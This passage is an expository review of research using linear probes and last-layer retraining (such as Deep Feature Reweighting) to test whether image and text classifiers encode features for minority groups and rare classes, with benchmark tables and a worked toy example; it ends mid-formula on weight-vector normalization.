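# Linear-probe evidence that neural networks encode features for minority groups and rare classes without relying on them

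## What does it mean for a feature to be encoded but unused?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed set. It passes the input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights in these layers so that the network labels a set of examples correctly. A classifier with high overall accuracy can still fail on particular kinds of input, usually those with few training examples. The network may never have formed an internal representation of what matters in those inputs, or it may have formed one and made the error only in the last step, from the representation to the label. Experiments published between 2019 and 2022 gave evidence for the second explanation. Researchers froze a trained network, fitted a new linear classifier to its internal activations, and got correct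 answers on many inputs that the network itself got wrong. A common summary is that the network encodes a feature but does not use it. This can obscure the possibility that the network does use the feature but gives it too little weight.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x with label y. ERM looks for the weights that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

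θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The training loss is a sum with one equally weighted term per example, so a kind of photograph that makes up 1% of the training set supplies 1% of the terms.

Training data often contain more than one pattern that predicts the label. A core feature determines the label, as the bird itself does in a bird classification task. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, as with the background when most waterbirds appear over water. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a medical case in which networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, so a network that relies on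 the background has a low average loss as long as the background and the bird usually match.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the data into groups to make such failures measurable. A group consists of the examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. A minority group has few examples and breaks the usual correlation, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy of any group. A network they trained with ERM on their bird dataset reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. It classified the training images correctly in every group, so the failure appeared only on new examples.

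The same authors studied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that targets this gap. It replaces the average in the formula above with a maximum, so training minimizes the mean loss of whichever group currently has the highest mean loss. Unlike ERM, it requires a group label for every training example. Group DRO serves mostly as a comparison below, because a method might raise worst-group accuracy by improving the network's internal description or by improving only the final step.

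An entire class can also be scarce, even without a spurious attribute. A rare class has few training examples and a frequent class has many. For example, a collection of animal photographs may contain thousands of dogs and a dozen okapis. The question is again whether the network encodes features it does not use, but the metric is accuracy on the rare classes instead of worst-group accuracy.

### The recurring datasets

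Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks. Researchers most often explain the problem using Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs using pixel-level masks and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

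| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

Kirichenko and colleagues print the four training sizes against the wrong groups, with 3,498 for waterbirds on water and 56 for landbirds on water. The error is easy to miss because the split within each bird type is 95 to 5 either way. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, and the full table in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) matches this.

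In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so even the small groups have enough images for a usable accuracy estimate. Published average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training set. An average of 97% therefore describes performance on data like the training data and is a poor guide to accuracy on the balanced test images.

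The CelebA hair colour dataset has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, labelled blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. About 94% of the blond people are women, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 photographs. This correlation arose naturally in the collected photographs.

Two benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, use text. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether a second sentence contradicts a first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word in the second sentence (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*), and roughly three quarters of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions. In the smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention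 of a gender, religion or other identity from a list of eight. The correlation is weaker than in the other datasets; by the published counts, 58% of toxic training comments mention a listed identity, against 38% of the rest. Kirichenko and colleagues score CivilComments by the worst of 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of label and identity, while Izmailov and colleagues merge the identities and use four groups, so their figures are not directly comparable.

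Dominoes and ColorMNIST are small synthetic image datasets that let the experimenter set how strongly a spurious feature correlates with the label. In Dominoes, the top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to tell apart and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the version, it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues made the halves agree in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, and at 100% the training set has no minority examples. ColorMNIST groups handwritten digits into five classes of two digits each and gives each class its own colour, with a correlation between colour and class that ranges from 80% to 100%.

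Studies of Waterbirds and CelebA usually use ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then train it further on Waterbirds or CelebA. Studies of the text tasks usually use BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. A feature found in a Waterbirds network may therefore come partly from the ImageNet training. The Dominoes networks start from random weights, which rules out pretraining as a source of their features.

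### The probe

Izmailov and colleagues write a classifier as the composition of two functions, m = h ∘ e. The feature extractor e consists of every layer except the last, and it maps an input x to a vector z = e(x), called the representation. In a ResNet-50, this vector has 2,048 coordinates. The last layer, h, is linear. It computes a score for each class by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the coordinates, with fixed weights, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. All the nonlinear layers are therefore in e.

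A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher fits to a network's frozen representation to test what can be read from it. A feature is decodable if a probe can predict it from the representation on new examples. A probe fitted to the representation just before the last layer has the same form as the last layer. If this probe succeeds where the network failed, then the network could also have succeeded with different weights in its last layer and no change to any earlier layer.

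Most work on spurious correlations uses Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) as its probe. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced DFR as a way to repair networks with poor worst-group accuracy using little compute. Izmailov and colleagues then used it to measure the quality of a representation.

1. Train the network with ERM on the whole imbalanced training set. Freeze the feature extractor and throw the last layer away.
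2. Run the held-out and test examples through the extractor and save their representations.
3. Standardize each coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one, with the mean and deviation computed on the held-out data that will train the new layer.
4. Form the reweighting set, a small set in which all groups have equal size: keep every held-out example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
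5. Fit a logistic regression to the reweighting set, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
6. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the ten sets of weights.
7. Apply the averaged classifier to the test representations and report worst-group accuracy.

The result of the last step is the probe accuracy. (A variant fits the same kind of classifier to the spurious attribute instead of the label, to see how well the background, say, can be read off.)

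Several of these choices affect the probe's accuracy. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so the reweighting set has 532 images for 2,048 coordinates, and a classifier without regularization could fit it perfectly using chance patterns. The L1 penalty adds λ Σ|wⱼ| to the loss, where the wⱼ are the weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. This pushes the weights of unhelpful coordinates to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues choose λ by fitting on half of the validation data and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on all of it. Without the penalty, probe accuracy fell by about five percentage points on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. Averaging three fits instead of using one raised accuracy on CelebA from 85% to 88.6%.

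The reweighting set should also consist of examples that the extractor did not train on. The network has already fitted its few minority training examples, so their representations differ from those of new minority examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the reweighting set from the training data instead, probe accuracy on CelebA dropped by more than seven points with the same frozen extractor. Probe accuracy is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a linear classifier can extract, because it comes from one classifier fitted in one way to a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and a better fit might extract more.

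### A network with two numbers

A toy case shows how a network can misclassify every member of a group even though its representation encodes the correct label. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the background a be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the feature extractor outputs the pair (y, a) without error. The last layer has weights (1, 2), so the score is y + 2a, and the network classifies the bird as a waterbird when the score is positive.

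In the majority groups, a = y, so the score is 3y, which has the same sign as y, and the prediction is correct. In the minority groups, a = −y, so the score is y − 2y = −y, and the prediction is always wrong. If bird and background agree in 95% of cases, average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. Yet a probe with weights (1, 0) recovers y from the representation without error.

DFR finds that probe, and it is possible to see why. Give the new classifier weights (u, v). For majority examples the score times the label is u + v, and for minority examples it is u − v. The reweighting set contains equally many of each, so the penalized logistic loss is

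½ log(1 + e^−(u+v)) + ½ log(1 + e^−(u−v)) + λ(|u| + |v|)

This expression is convex and stays the same when v is replaced by −v, so for any u it is smallest at v = 0. Because the groups are balanced, putting weight on the background cannot reduce it. With v = 0, the expression is smallest at u = log(1/λ − 1), which is positive whenever λ is below one half. The fitted score is then u·y, which is right in all four groups.

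The example assumes the faulty weights (1, 2). It does not explain why ERM would learn them when (1, 0) does better on the training data too, and a real extractor is noisier than this one. But it lets us define exactly how a model may fail on minority groups. The core feature may be absent, in which case the extractor outputs (0, a) and nothing from the bird reaches the last layer. It may be present but ignored, in which case the representation is (y, a) and the last layer gives y a weight of zero. Or it may be present but outweighed, as with the weights (1, 2).

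| Core feature | Representation | Score | Average and worst-group accuracy | Probe accuracy | Score when y flips from +1 to −1 (a = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (0, a) | 2a | 95%, 0% | 0% | stays at 2 |
| Ignored | (y, a) | 2a | 95%, 0% | 100% | stays at 2 |
| Outweighed | (y, a) | y + 2a | 95%, 0% | 100% | falls from 3 to 1 |

The three networks have the same accuracy because they give the same answer to every input. The probe can identify the network that lacks the core feature. A classifier that uses only the background must give a waterbird and a landbird on the same background the same label, so its accuracy on one of those two groups is 0%. Random noise in the representation could raise accuracy on the worse group, but never above 50% with two classes. The probe can't distinguish the network that ignores the feature from the one in which the feature is outweighed, because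 it discards the weights in which those networks differ.

In this literature, "decodable" nearly always means decodable by a linear classifier, so a failed probe shows only that the feature is absent in linearly decodable form. Suppose the extractor outputs (y·a, a). Multiplying the two coordinates recovers y, but no weighted sum of them separates waterbirds from landbirds, so a linear probe would fail, as would any last layer.

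The choice of test data matters as much as the form of the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a feature is linearly represented at a given place in a network, over a given distribution of inputs, if some linear map predicts it there with an expected loss no greater than a stated tolerance. Suppose the extractor outputs (0, a), and bird and background agree in 95% of the data. The rule "water means waterbird" then predicts the bird with 5% error, so a tolerance of 5% would count the bird as represented even though the extractor has lost it. Over group-balanced data, the same rule is wrong half the time. A probe's average accuracy on data like the training data can therefore suggest that a core feature is encoded when it is not. Worst-group accuracy avoids this error, so probe accuracy here means worst-group accuracy unless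 another measure is named.

Lee and colleagues also separate the formation of a representation from its use. A probe can test formation, which is the path from the input to the representation. Testing use, the path from the representation to the output, requires changing the feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should. Accordingly, a feature counts as used here if removing or altering it, inside the network or in the input, changes the network's own output. The last column of the table shows the results of such a test. Flipping y doesn't change the output of the network that ignores the bird. In the network with weights (1, 2), it lowers the score from 3 to 1. The answer remains "waterbird", so the bird is used, but not enough to decide the case. A test that recorded only the final answer would have missed this. Strictly speaking, only a feature with zero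 weight can be "encoded but unused".

On Waterbirds, the evidence suggests that the background outweighs the core feature. A network that used only the background, and identified it correctly, would misclassify nearly every waterbird on land, but the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues got 60% of its worst group right. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their networks did much better when the background was replaced with plain grey, as a score of y + 2a would if a were set to zero. They also found that the score for a full image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which matches the additive form of the toy example. The Dominoes result is harder to interpret. When the two halves agreed perfectly during training, worst-group accuracy fell to 0%, which would happen whether the core feature was absent, ignored or outweighed.

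## Do networks trained on spurious correlations still encode the core feature?

Networks trained on spurious correlations usually still encode the core feature, although the evidence is stronger for images than for text. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on data with spurious correlations of different strengths, up to 100%. They looked for the core feature by removing the spurious feature from the test images and by fitting a probe. Both approaches usually recovered it, even from networks with very low worst-group accuracy. When the correlation was perfect, however, a control experiment in the paper's appendix explains part of the apparent success.

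### Waterbirds with the background removed

In the standard Waterbirds training set, the bird matches the background in 95% of images. Kirichenko and colleagues also made a 50% version by swapping the backgrounds of as few images as possible, a 100% version by discarding all the minority images, and a version that shows each bird on plain grey. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version with ERM and tested it on ordinary images and on bird-only images. They then reversed the task, so that the network classified the background and the bird was the spurious feature. For this task, they replaced the bird-only test images with scenes without a bird.

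| Training images | Classify the bird: ordinary test images | Classify the bird: bird-only test images | Classify the background: ordinary test images | Classify the background: background-only test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94% | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| Core feature only | 75.2% | 95.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

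All figures are worst-group accuracies. On bird-only images there are just two groups, waterbirds and landbirds.

As the match between bird and background rises from 50% to 100%, accuracy on ordinary images falls by more than 50 percentage points. Accuracy on bird-only images stays within one point of 94%. The network trained at 100% is the most surprising case, because the background alone predicted every label in its training set. It still told waterbirds from landbirds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. (This test changes the input and records the network's own answer, so it bears on whether the network uses the bird as well as on whether it encodes the bird.)

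When the task was reversed so that the network had to classify the scene, the bird misled it about as badly as the background had in the original task, with 36.1% worst-group accuracy at a 100% match. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the bias towards backgrounds that researchers often attribute to image classifiers.

A network can also score poorly on ordinary images without having learned a spurious correlation. The network trained on birds against grey had no backgrounds to learn from, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, close to the 73.8% of the network trained at 95%, apparently because the unfamiliar backgrounds disturbed its predictions. This did not happen in the reversed task, where a network trained on empty scenes still scored 91.8% on scenes with birds.

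The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have encoded much of the bird information before ERM training began. A probe on an ImageNet network with no Waterbirds training reaches 88.7% worst-group accuracy. The bird-only results therefore show that training on correlated data leaves this information intact, but not that ERM learns it from such data.

### Probe accuracy on the four benchmarks

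Kirichenko and colleagues next applied DFR to ERM networks on two image benchmarks and two text benchmarks.

| Dataset | ERM worst-group accuracy | Probe accuracy | ERM average | Average after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

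The probe improves worst-group accuracy over the original last layer on all four datasets, by 41 points on CelebA, 18 on Waterbirds, 14.5 on CivilComments and under 9 on MultiNLI. It removes between 70% and 80% of the worst group's errors on the image datasets, about a third on CivilComments and about a quarter on MultiNLI. After DFR, worst-group accuracy is within three points of the average on Waterbirds and CelebA, but still 7 points below it on MultiNLI and 17 below on CivilComments.

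MultiNLI had less room for improvement. The ERM network averages 82.8%, so bringing the worst group up to the average would have added about 17 points, and the probe gained roughly half of that. The limited room doesn't explain the whole shortfall, since group DRO reached 77.7% on the same worst group by training the entire network with group labels. Negation words may also be a poor example of a spurious feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a classifier might need them to recognize entailment. Adding "not" to a sentence changes what follows from it, whereas a photograph's background can change without changing the bird. If negation is partly relevant, a balanced reweighting set trains the probe to ignore useful information.

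A probe also learns from its own training data, so its accuracy might come from the group-balanced reweighting set rather than the frozen extractor. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained increasingly large parts of the network from scratch on that set. Retraining only the last layer gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and retraining everything gave 35.6% and 77.8%. On Waterbirds, a few hundred balanced images are far too few to train a bird classifier from scratch, so the probe's accuracy must come from the extractor. The evidence is weaker for CelebA, where a network can learn a good deal about hair colour from the balanced photographs alone.

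Worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to representation quality. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds, the ERM networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while probe accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 93.1%. The network with the lowest worst-group accuracy also had the lowest probe accuracy, but the network with the highest worst-group accuracy had a probe accuracy of 89.5%, below that of several others. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy across four combinations was 40.6% to 46.9% before DFR and 85.6% to 88.3% after it.

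### Training without minority examples

The minority groups in these datasets contain a few examples, and ERM might learn the core feature from them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained the extractors without the minority groups. In this experiment they drew the reweighting set from the training data, including the examples they had removed. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so the probe trained on 224 images.

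| Dataset | ERM, all groups | ERM, no minority examples | Probe on the extractor trained without minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

(The Waterbirds network here used different training settings from the one that scored 38.4% above.)

Removing the minority groups severely reduced the ERM classifiers' performance on three datasets but barely affected the probes. On CelebA, the probe did as well as it had with an extractor trained on every group. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that representations learned without minority examples are good enough to match the best available methods on the image benchmarks.

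Some of these four experiments are more demanding than others, because removing the minority groups affects each dataset differently. In CelebA the only minority group is blond men. Without them, every blond person in the training set is a woman, but women without blond hair still outnumber blond women by about three to one. Gender alone therefore cannot predict the label, and the network has to encode hair colour to classify the women correctly. The probe shows that what the network learned about women's hair carries over to men, which is useful but not very surprising. MultiNLI is similar. More than nine in ten of its training pairs contain no negation word, and the network can classify those only by comparing the two sentences. This may be why the minority pairs made no difference to ERM accuracy on MultiNLI.

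Waterbirds and CivilComments are the harder tests because, once the minority groups are removed, a network could reach zero training loss on either dataset without encoding the core feature. The background then predicts the bird in every Waterbirds training image, and in CivilComments every toxic comment mentions one of the listed identities and no other comment does. Removing the two "minority" groups from CivilComments also discards about 38% of the training comments, by the published counts. The probe still reaches 66.5% accuracy, only 3.6 points below an extractor trained on all the data and 58 points above the network's own last layer.

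All of these networks began with pretrained weights. Testing whether ERM can itself produce a core feature that the network doesn't need requires starting from random weights.

### Dominoes and ColorMNIST

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a smaller image network, from random weights on each version of Dominoes. The easy digit in the top half of each image is the spurious feature, and the digit, garment or vehicle in the bottom half is the core feature. Shah and colleagues (2020) had used the same kind of image to argue that networks rely entirely on simple features and ignore complex ones. But they tested only a 100% spurious correlation and measured only the accuracy of the network's final answer, which cannot show whether the network still encodes the core feature.

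Blacking out the top half of the test images works less well here than blacking out backgrounds does in the bird-only test. Like the digit 1, a black area has few white pixels, so a network that relies only on the top half may classify the blank as a 1. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used a probe fitted to ordinary group-balanced images. For comparison, they trained and tested another network on images with a blank top half to estimate the accuracy one could expect without the spurious feature.

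At correlations of 95% and 99%, the probe almost matched this comparison network on all three versions of Dominoes. At 100%, where the network's own worst-group accuracy was 0%, the probe remained accurate on the digits (about 99%) and the clothing, but not on cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature can be decoded with high accuracy unless the correlation is 100% and the core feature is much harder than the spurious one, as it is in the car and truck images.

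On ColorMNIST, worst-group accuracy declines as the correlation between class and colour grows. With no correlation, a small convolutional network trained with ERM reached 94.5% worst-group accuracy.

| Correlation between class and colour | ERM worst-group accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

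At a correlation of 0.95, the network has lost more than half its worst-group accuracy, while the probe is only three points below the network trained without a correlation. The representation gets clearly worse between 0.95 and 0.995. The number of exceptions probably matters. With about 54,000 training images, a correlation of 0.95 leaves roughly 2,700 digits in the wrong colour, and 0.995 leaves about 270, spread over twenty combinations of class and colour. With those 270 images, probe accuracy is only three points higher than with none.

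Still, 77.3% is far above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. At a correlation of 1.0, the digit's shape can be decoded from the network even though it misclassifies every test image in at least one group and could have classified its entire training set by colour.

### What a network trained on the easy digit already encodes

High probe accuracy shows that the core feature is decodable, but not that it became decodable because the network trained on images containing it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Dominoes by training a network on the easy digit alone, to tell 0 from 1. They then froze the network and fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom half of complete Dominoes images. The network had never trained on the bottom half, so any success had to come from features it had learned for the easy digit.

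The new last layer classified the bottom half with 92.5% accuracy for the digits, 92.1% for the clothing and 61.4% for the vehicles, where guessing would give 50%. This probably works because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image. Filters that respond to the strokes of a 0 or a 1 will also respond to the strokes of a 7 and to the outline of a coat, but they help little in telling a car from a truck in a colour photograph.

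The control most undermines the clothing result at 100% correlation. Probe accuracy there was comparable to the 92.1% of the control, a network trained without any clothing images, so training on coats and dresses had added little or nothing that a probe could detect. The feature is still decodable from the network, but the result is not evidence that ERM learns a complex feature alongside a perfectly correlated simple one.

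For the vehicles at 100% correlation, the probe again performed about as well as the control, which here was not much better than chance. This is the paper's clearest case of a network failing to encode a core feature in linearly decodable form.

For the digits, the probe reached 99% accuracy at 100% correlation, compared with 92.5% for the control network trained on the easy digit alone. Training on the complete images must therefore have improved the features for the bottom half. This is possible because at 100% correlation the bottom half predicts the label as reliably as the top half, and ERM can strengthen features for both. At 95% and 99% correlation, probe accuracy was also higher than the control's for every version of Dominoes.

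The paper reports no equivalent control for ColorMNIST. Such a control would be a network trained to classify patches of colour and probed for the digit's shape. The Dominoes control shows that filters trained for another purpose can make digits fairly easy to decode, so the same effect might explain part of the 77.3% accuracy at perfect correlation. The results at correlations of 0.95 and below are stronger evidence, because they come close to the accuracy of a network trained without the correlation.

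### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Besides the artificial datasets Waterbirds, Dominoes and ColorMNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They used images from nine broad classes, including some that show an object on a randomly chosen background. A last layer fitted to the ordinary photographs classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds and 86% on random ones, which suggests that the representation contains both object and background. When they fitted a new last layer to images with random backgrounds, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a change of background rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. The share of images that the classifier labelled by their background fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%, so much of the reliance on backgrounds remained.

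The results for texture are weaker still. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, ImageNet classifiers usually classify it by texture. Shape bias, the share of answers that follow the shape, was 21.4% for the standard network. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which style transfer has removed the usual textures. This raised shape bias to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 11 points. A network trained on the stylized images from the start has a shape bias of 81.4%, so refitting the last layer closed only about a fifth of the difference.

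Last-layer retraining comes closer to full training when both use a mixture of ordinary and stylized images. Refitting the last layer gave a shape bias of 30.6%, and training the whole network gave 34.7%. Shape is evidently present in the standard representation, but not in a form that lets a linear classifier rely on it as heavily as a network trained without texture cues does. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that retraining from scratch is still better for maximizing shape bias.

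### Parallel findings and later work

The idea that the fault may lie in the last layer predates DFR. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) studied networks with far more parameters than training examples. Such networks tend to have low average error but high error on rare groups, and Menon and colleagues asked whether this bias was in the representation or the classification layer. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they froze all but the last layer of an ERM network and retrained that layer, for example on data with many majority examples removed. This was competitive with methods that change how the whole network trains.

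Menon and colleagues also tried a correction that leaves the last layer as it is. An ordinary two-class classifier predicts the positive class when its score is above a fixed threshold. They let the threshold depend on the spurious attribute a, and chose its values on a validation set:

predict +1 if s(x) > t_a, and −1 otherwise

In the toy network with weights (1, 2), the score is y + 2a. Subtracting a threshold of 2a leaves y, so every prediction is correct. If a network ignores the core feature, its score is just 2a, and the same subtraction leaves zero for both waterbirds and landbirds. A threshold that varies with a can therefore repair a network only if the core feature already affects its score. Menon and colleagues found that the scores of different groups were consistently shifted relative to one another, and that correcting the threshold worked well. This supports the view that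 these networks use the core feature but give more weight to the spurious one. The method requires knowing the spurious attribute of each test example.

Menon and colleagues also found that, with either correction applied, a larger network could have lower worst-group error, although earlier work had suggested that larger networks do worse on rare groups. Added capacity may thus improve the features in a way that shows only once the classifier is corrected. They limited these claims to "certain settings".

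Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) reached a similar conclusion about domain generalization in *Domain-Adjusted Regression or: ERM May Already Learn Features Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In domain generalization, a network trains on data from several known sources, or domains, and has to work on a domain from which it has no training data. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the paper showed that an ERM network performs strongly on the new domain once its last layer is refitted there. Rosenfeld and colleagues called this "cheating", because the problem rules out access to data from the new domain, and used it only to motivate another method. The two papers share no datasets or experiments, so their agreement does not depend on a single benchmark. The parallel is imperfect, though, because a new domain can differ from the old ones in many ways other than a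 broken correlation.

Later comparisons have mostly supported refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Change Is Hard*, tested many robustness methods on spurious correlation benchmarks with unknown spurious attributes and found that DFR had the best average performance. Holstege and colleagues describe last-layer methods as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient. They cite *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of the effectiveness, and Le and colleagues (2024) and Ye and colleagues (2023) for cases where a new last layer is not enough.

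Holstege and colleagues also reran DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI with the representation left unchanged, standardized per coordinate, or whitened, which also removes the correlations between coordinates. On Waterbirds, whitening gave DFR higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative. On CelebA and MultiNLI it made no statistically significant difference, so the small gain on MultiNLI is probably not due to the standardization step in the original recipe.

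Their Waterbirds replication, however, used an L2 penalty on the weights instead of L1, and its validation set keeps the 95% correlation of the training set. That validation set has only 13 images of waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard one, so each balanced sample contains 52 images instead of 532. With so few examples, data preparation can easily affect what the probe recovers, and a low probe accuracy would be weak evidence that the core feature is missing.

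## Do networks trained on imbalanced classes encode features for rare classes?

Networks trained on imbalanced classes encode features for the rare ones. On the most common benchmark, fitting a new last layer to the frozen representation more than triples accuracy on rare classes. These features are probably worse than those learned from balanced data, but how much worse is uncertain for rare classes.

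A network trained on imbalanced classes can fail even without a spurious attribute like the background in Waterbirds. The last layer gives class k the score w_k · z + b_k, where z is the representation, so the network can misclassify examples of a rare class just because the class's weight vector w_k is short. Suppose the first coordinate of z is high for dogs and the second is high for okapis, and a photograph of an okapi produces (0.5, 0.8). With weights (2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "okapi", the scores are 1.0 and 0.8, and the network answers "dog". If both weight vectors had length one, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.8, and the network would correctly answer "okapi". The okapi feature contributes to the okapi score in both cases, but the larger dog weight outweighs it in the first.

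### Four ways of sampling the same images

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked whether methods for imbalanced data improve the representation or only the last layer. Their main dataset was ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with about 116,000 training images in 1,000 classes, ranging from 1,280 images in the largest class to 5 in the smallest. "LT" stands for "long-tailed", the usual name for data with a few frequent classes and many rarer ones. They counted classes with more than 100 images as frequent and those with fewer than 20 as rare, and tested on the same number of images from each class.

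During training, a sampling scheme determines how often the network sees each class. If class j has n_j images, the probability that the next image comes from it is

p_j = n_j^q / Σᵢ nᵢ^q

Ordinary sampling sets q = 1, so every image is equally likely. Class-balanced sampling sets q = 0, so every class is equally likely, and square-root sampling sets q = ½. Progressive sampling moves gradually from ordinary to class-balanced sampling during training.

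Kang and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, for 90 epochs under each scheme. They then froze the extractor and fitted a new last layer for 10 epochs with class-balanced sampling. Unlike DFR, this refit reuses the imbalanced training images and needs no held-out data.

| Sampling during training | Last layer | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
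| Ordinary | original | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Class-balanced | original | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Square-root | original | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Progressive | original | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary | refitted | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% | 49.6% |

With the original last layers, ordinary sampling had the lowest accuracy on rare classes. After the last layer of every network was refitted, the representation from ordinary sampling was the best overall and on medium-frequency and rare classes. Another scheme beat it only on frequent classes.

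A possible reason is that class-balanced sampling gives the network many chances to memorize the rare images but few to learn from the variety in the frequent classes. Each class supplies about 116 images per epoch, so the network sees each image of a five-image class about 23 times per epoch, but each image of the largest class only once every 11 epochs.

Kang and colleagues concluded that data imbalance "might not be an issue" in learning good representations. Their experiment supports a narrower claim about which of the four schemes makes the best use of an imbalanced dataset. All four draw on the same imbalanced images, and the experiment does not include an extractor trained on balanced data for comparison.

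### Why rare classes still lag after refitting

Refitting the last layer reduces the accuracy gap between frequent and rare classes on ImageNet-LT from 58 percentage points to 34. The refit itself may cause part of the remaining gap. The new last layer has to learn some rare classes from as few as five images, and the extractor has already fitted those images, a problem that also lowered DFR's accuracy on CelebA.

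Kang and colleagues also retrained more than the last layer, but this lowered rare-class accuracy. Retraining the final block as well gave 24.5%, against 27.0% for the last layer alone in that experiment, and retraining the whole network gave 22.8% or 24.5%, depending on the learning rate. Rare-class accuracy also fell when they used a nonlinear classifier on the frozen representation, from 26.8% with a linear classifier to about 25% with two layers and 24% with three. These results could mean that the representation lacks further information, or that there are too few images per class for a classifier to find it.

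A simpler correction gives better evidence about the original last layer. After ordinary training, the length of a class's weight vector tends to grow with the number of training images in the class. Kang and colleagues therefore kept the direction of each vector and changed only its length:

w̃_j = w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ

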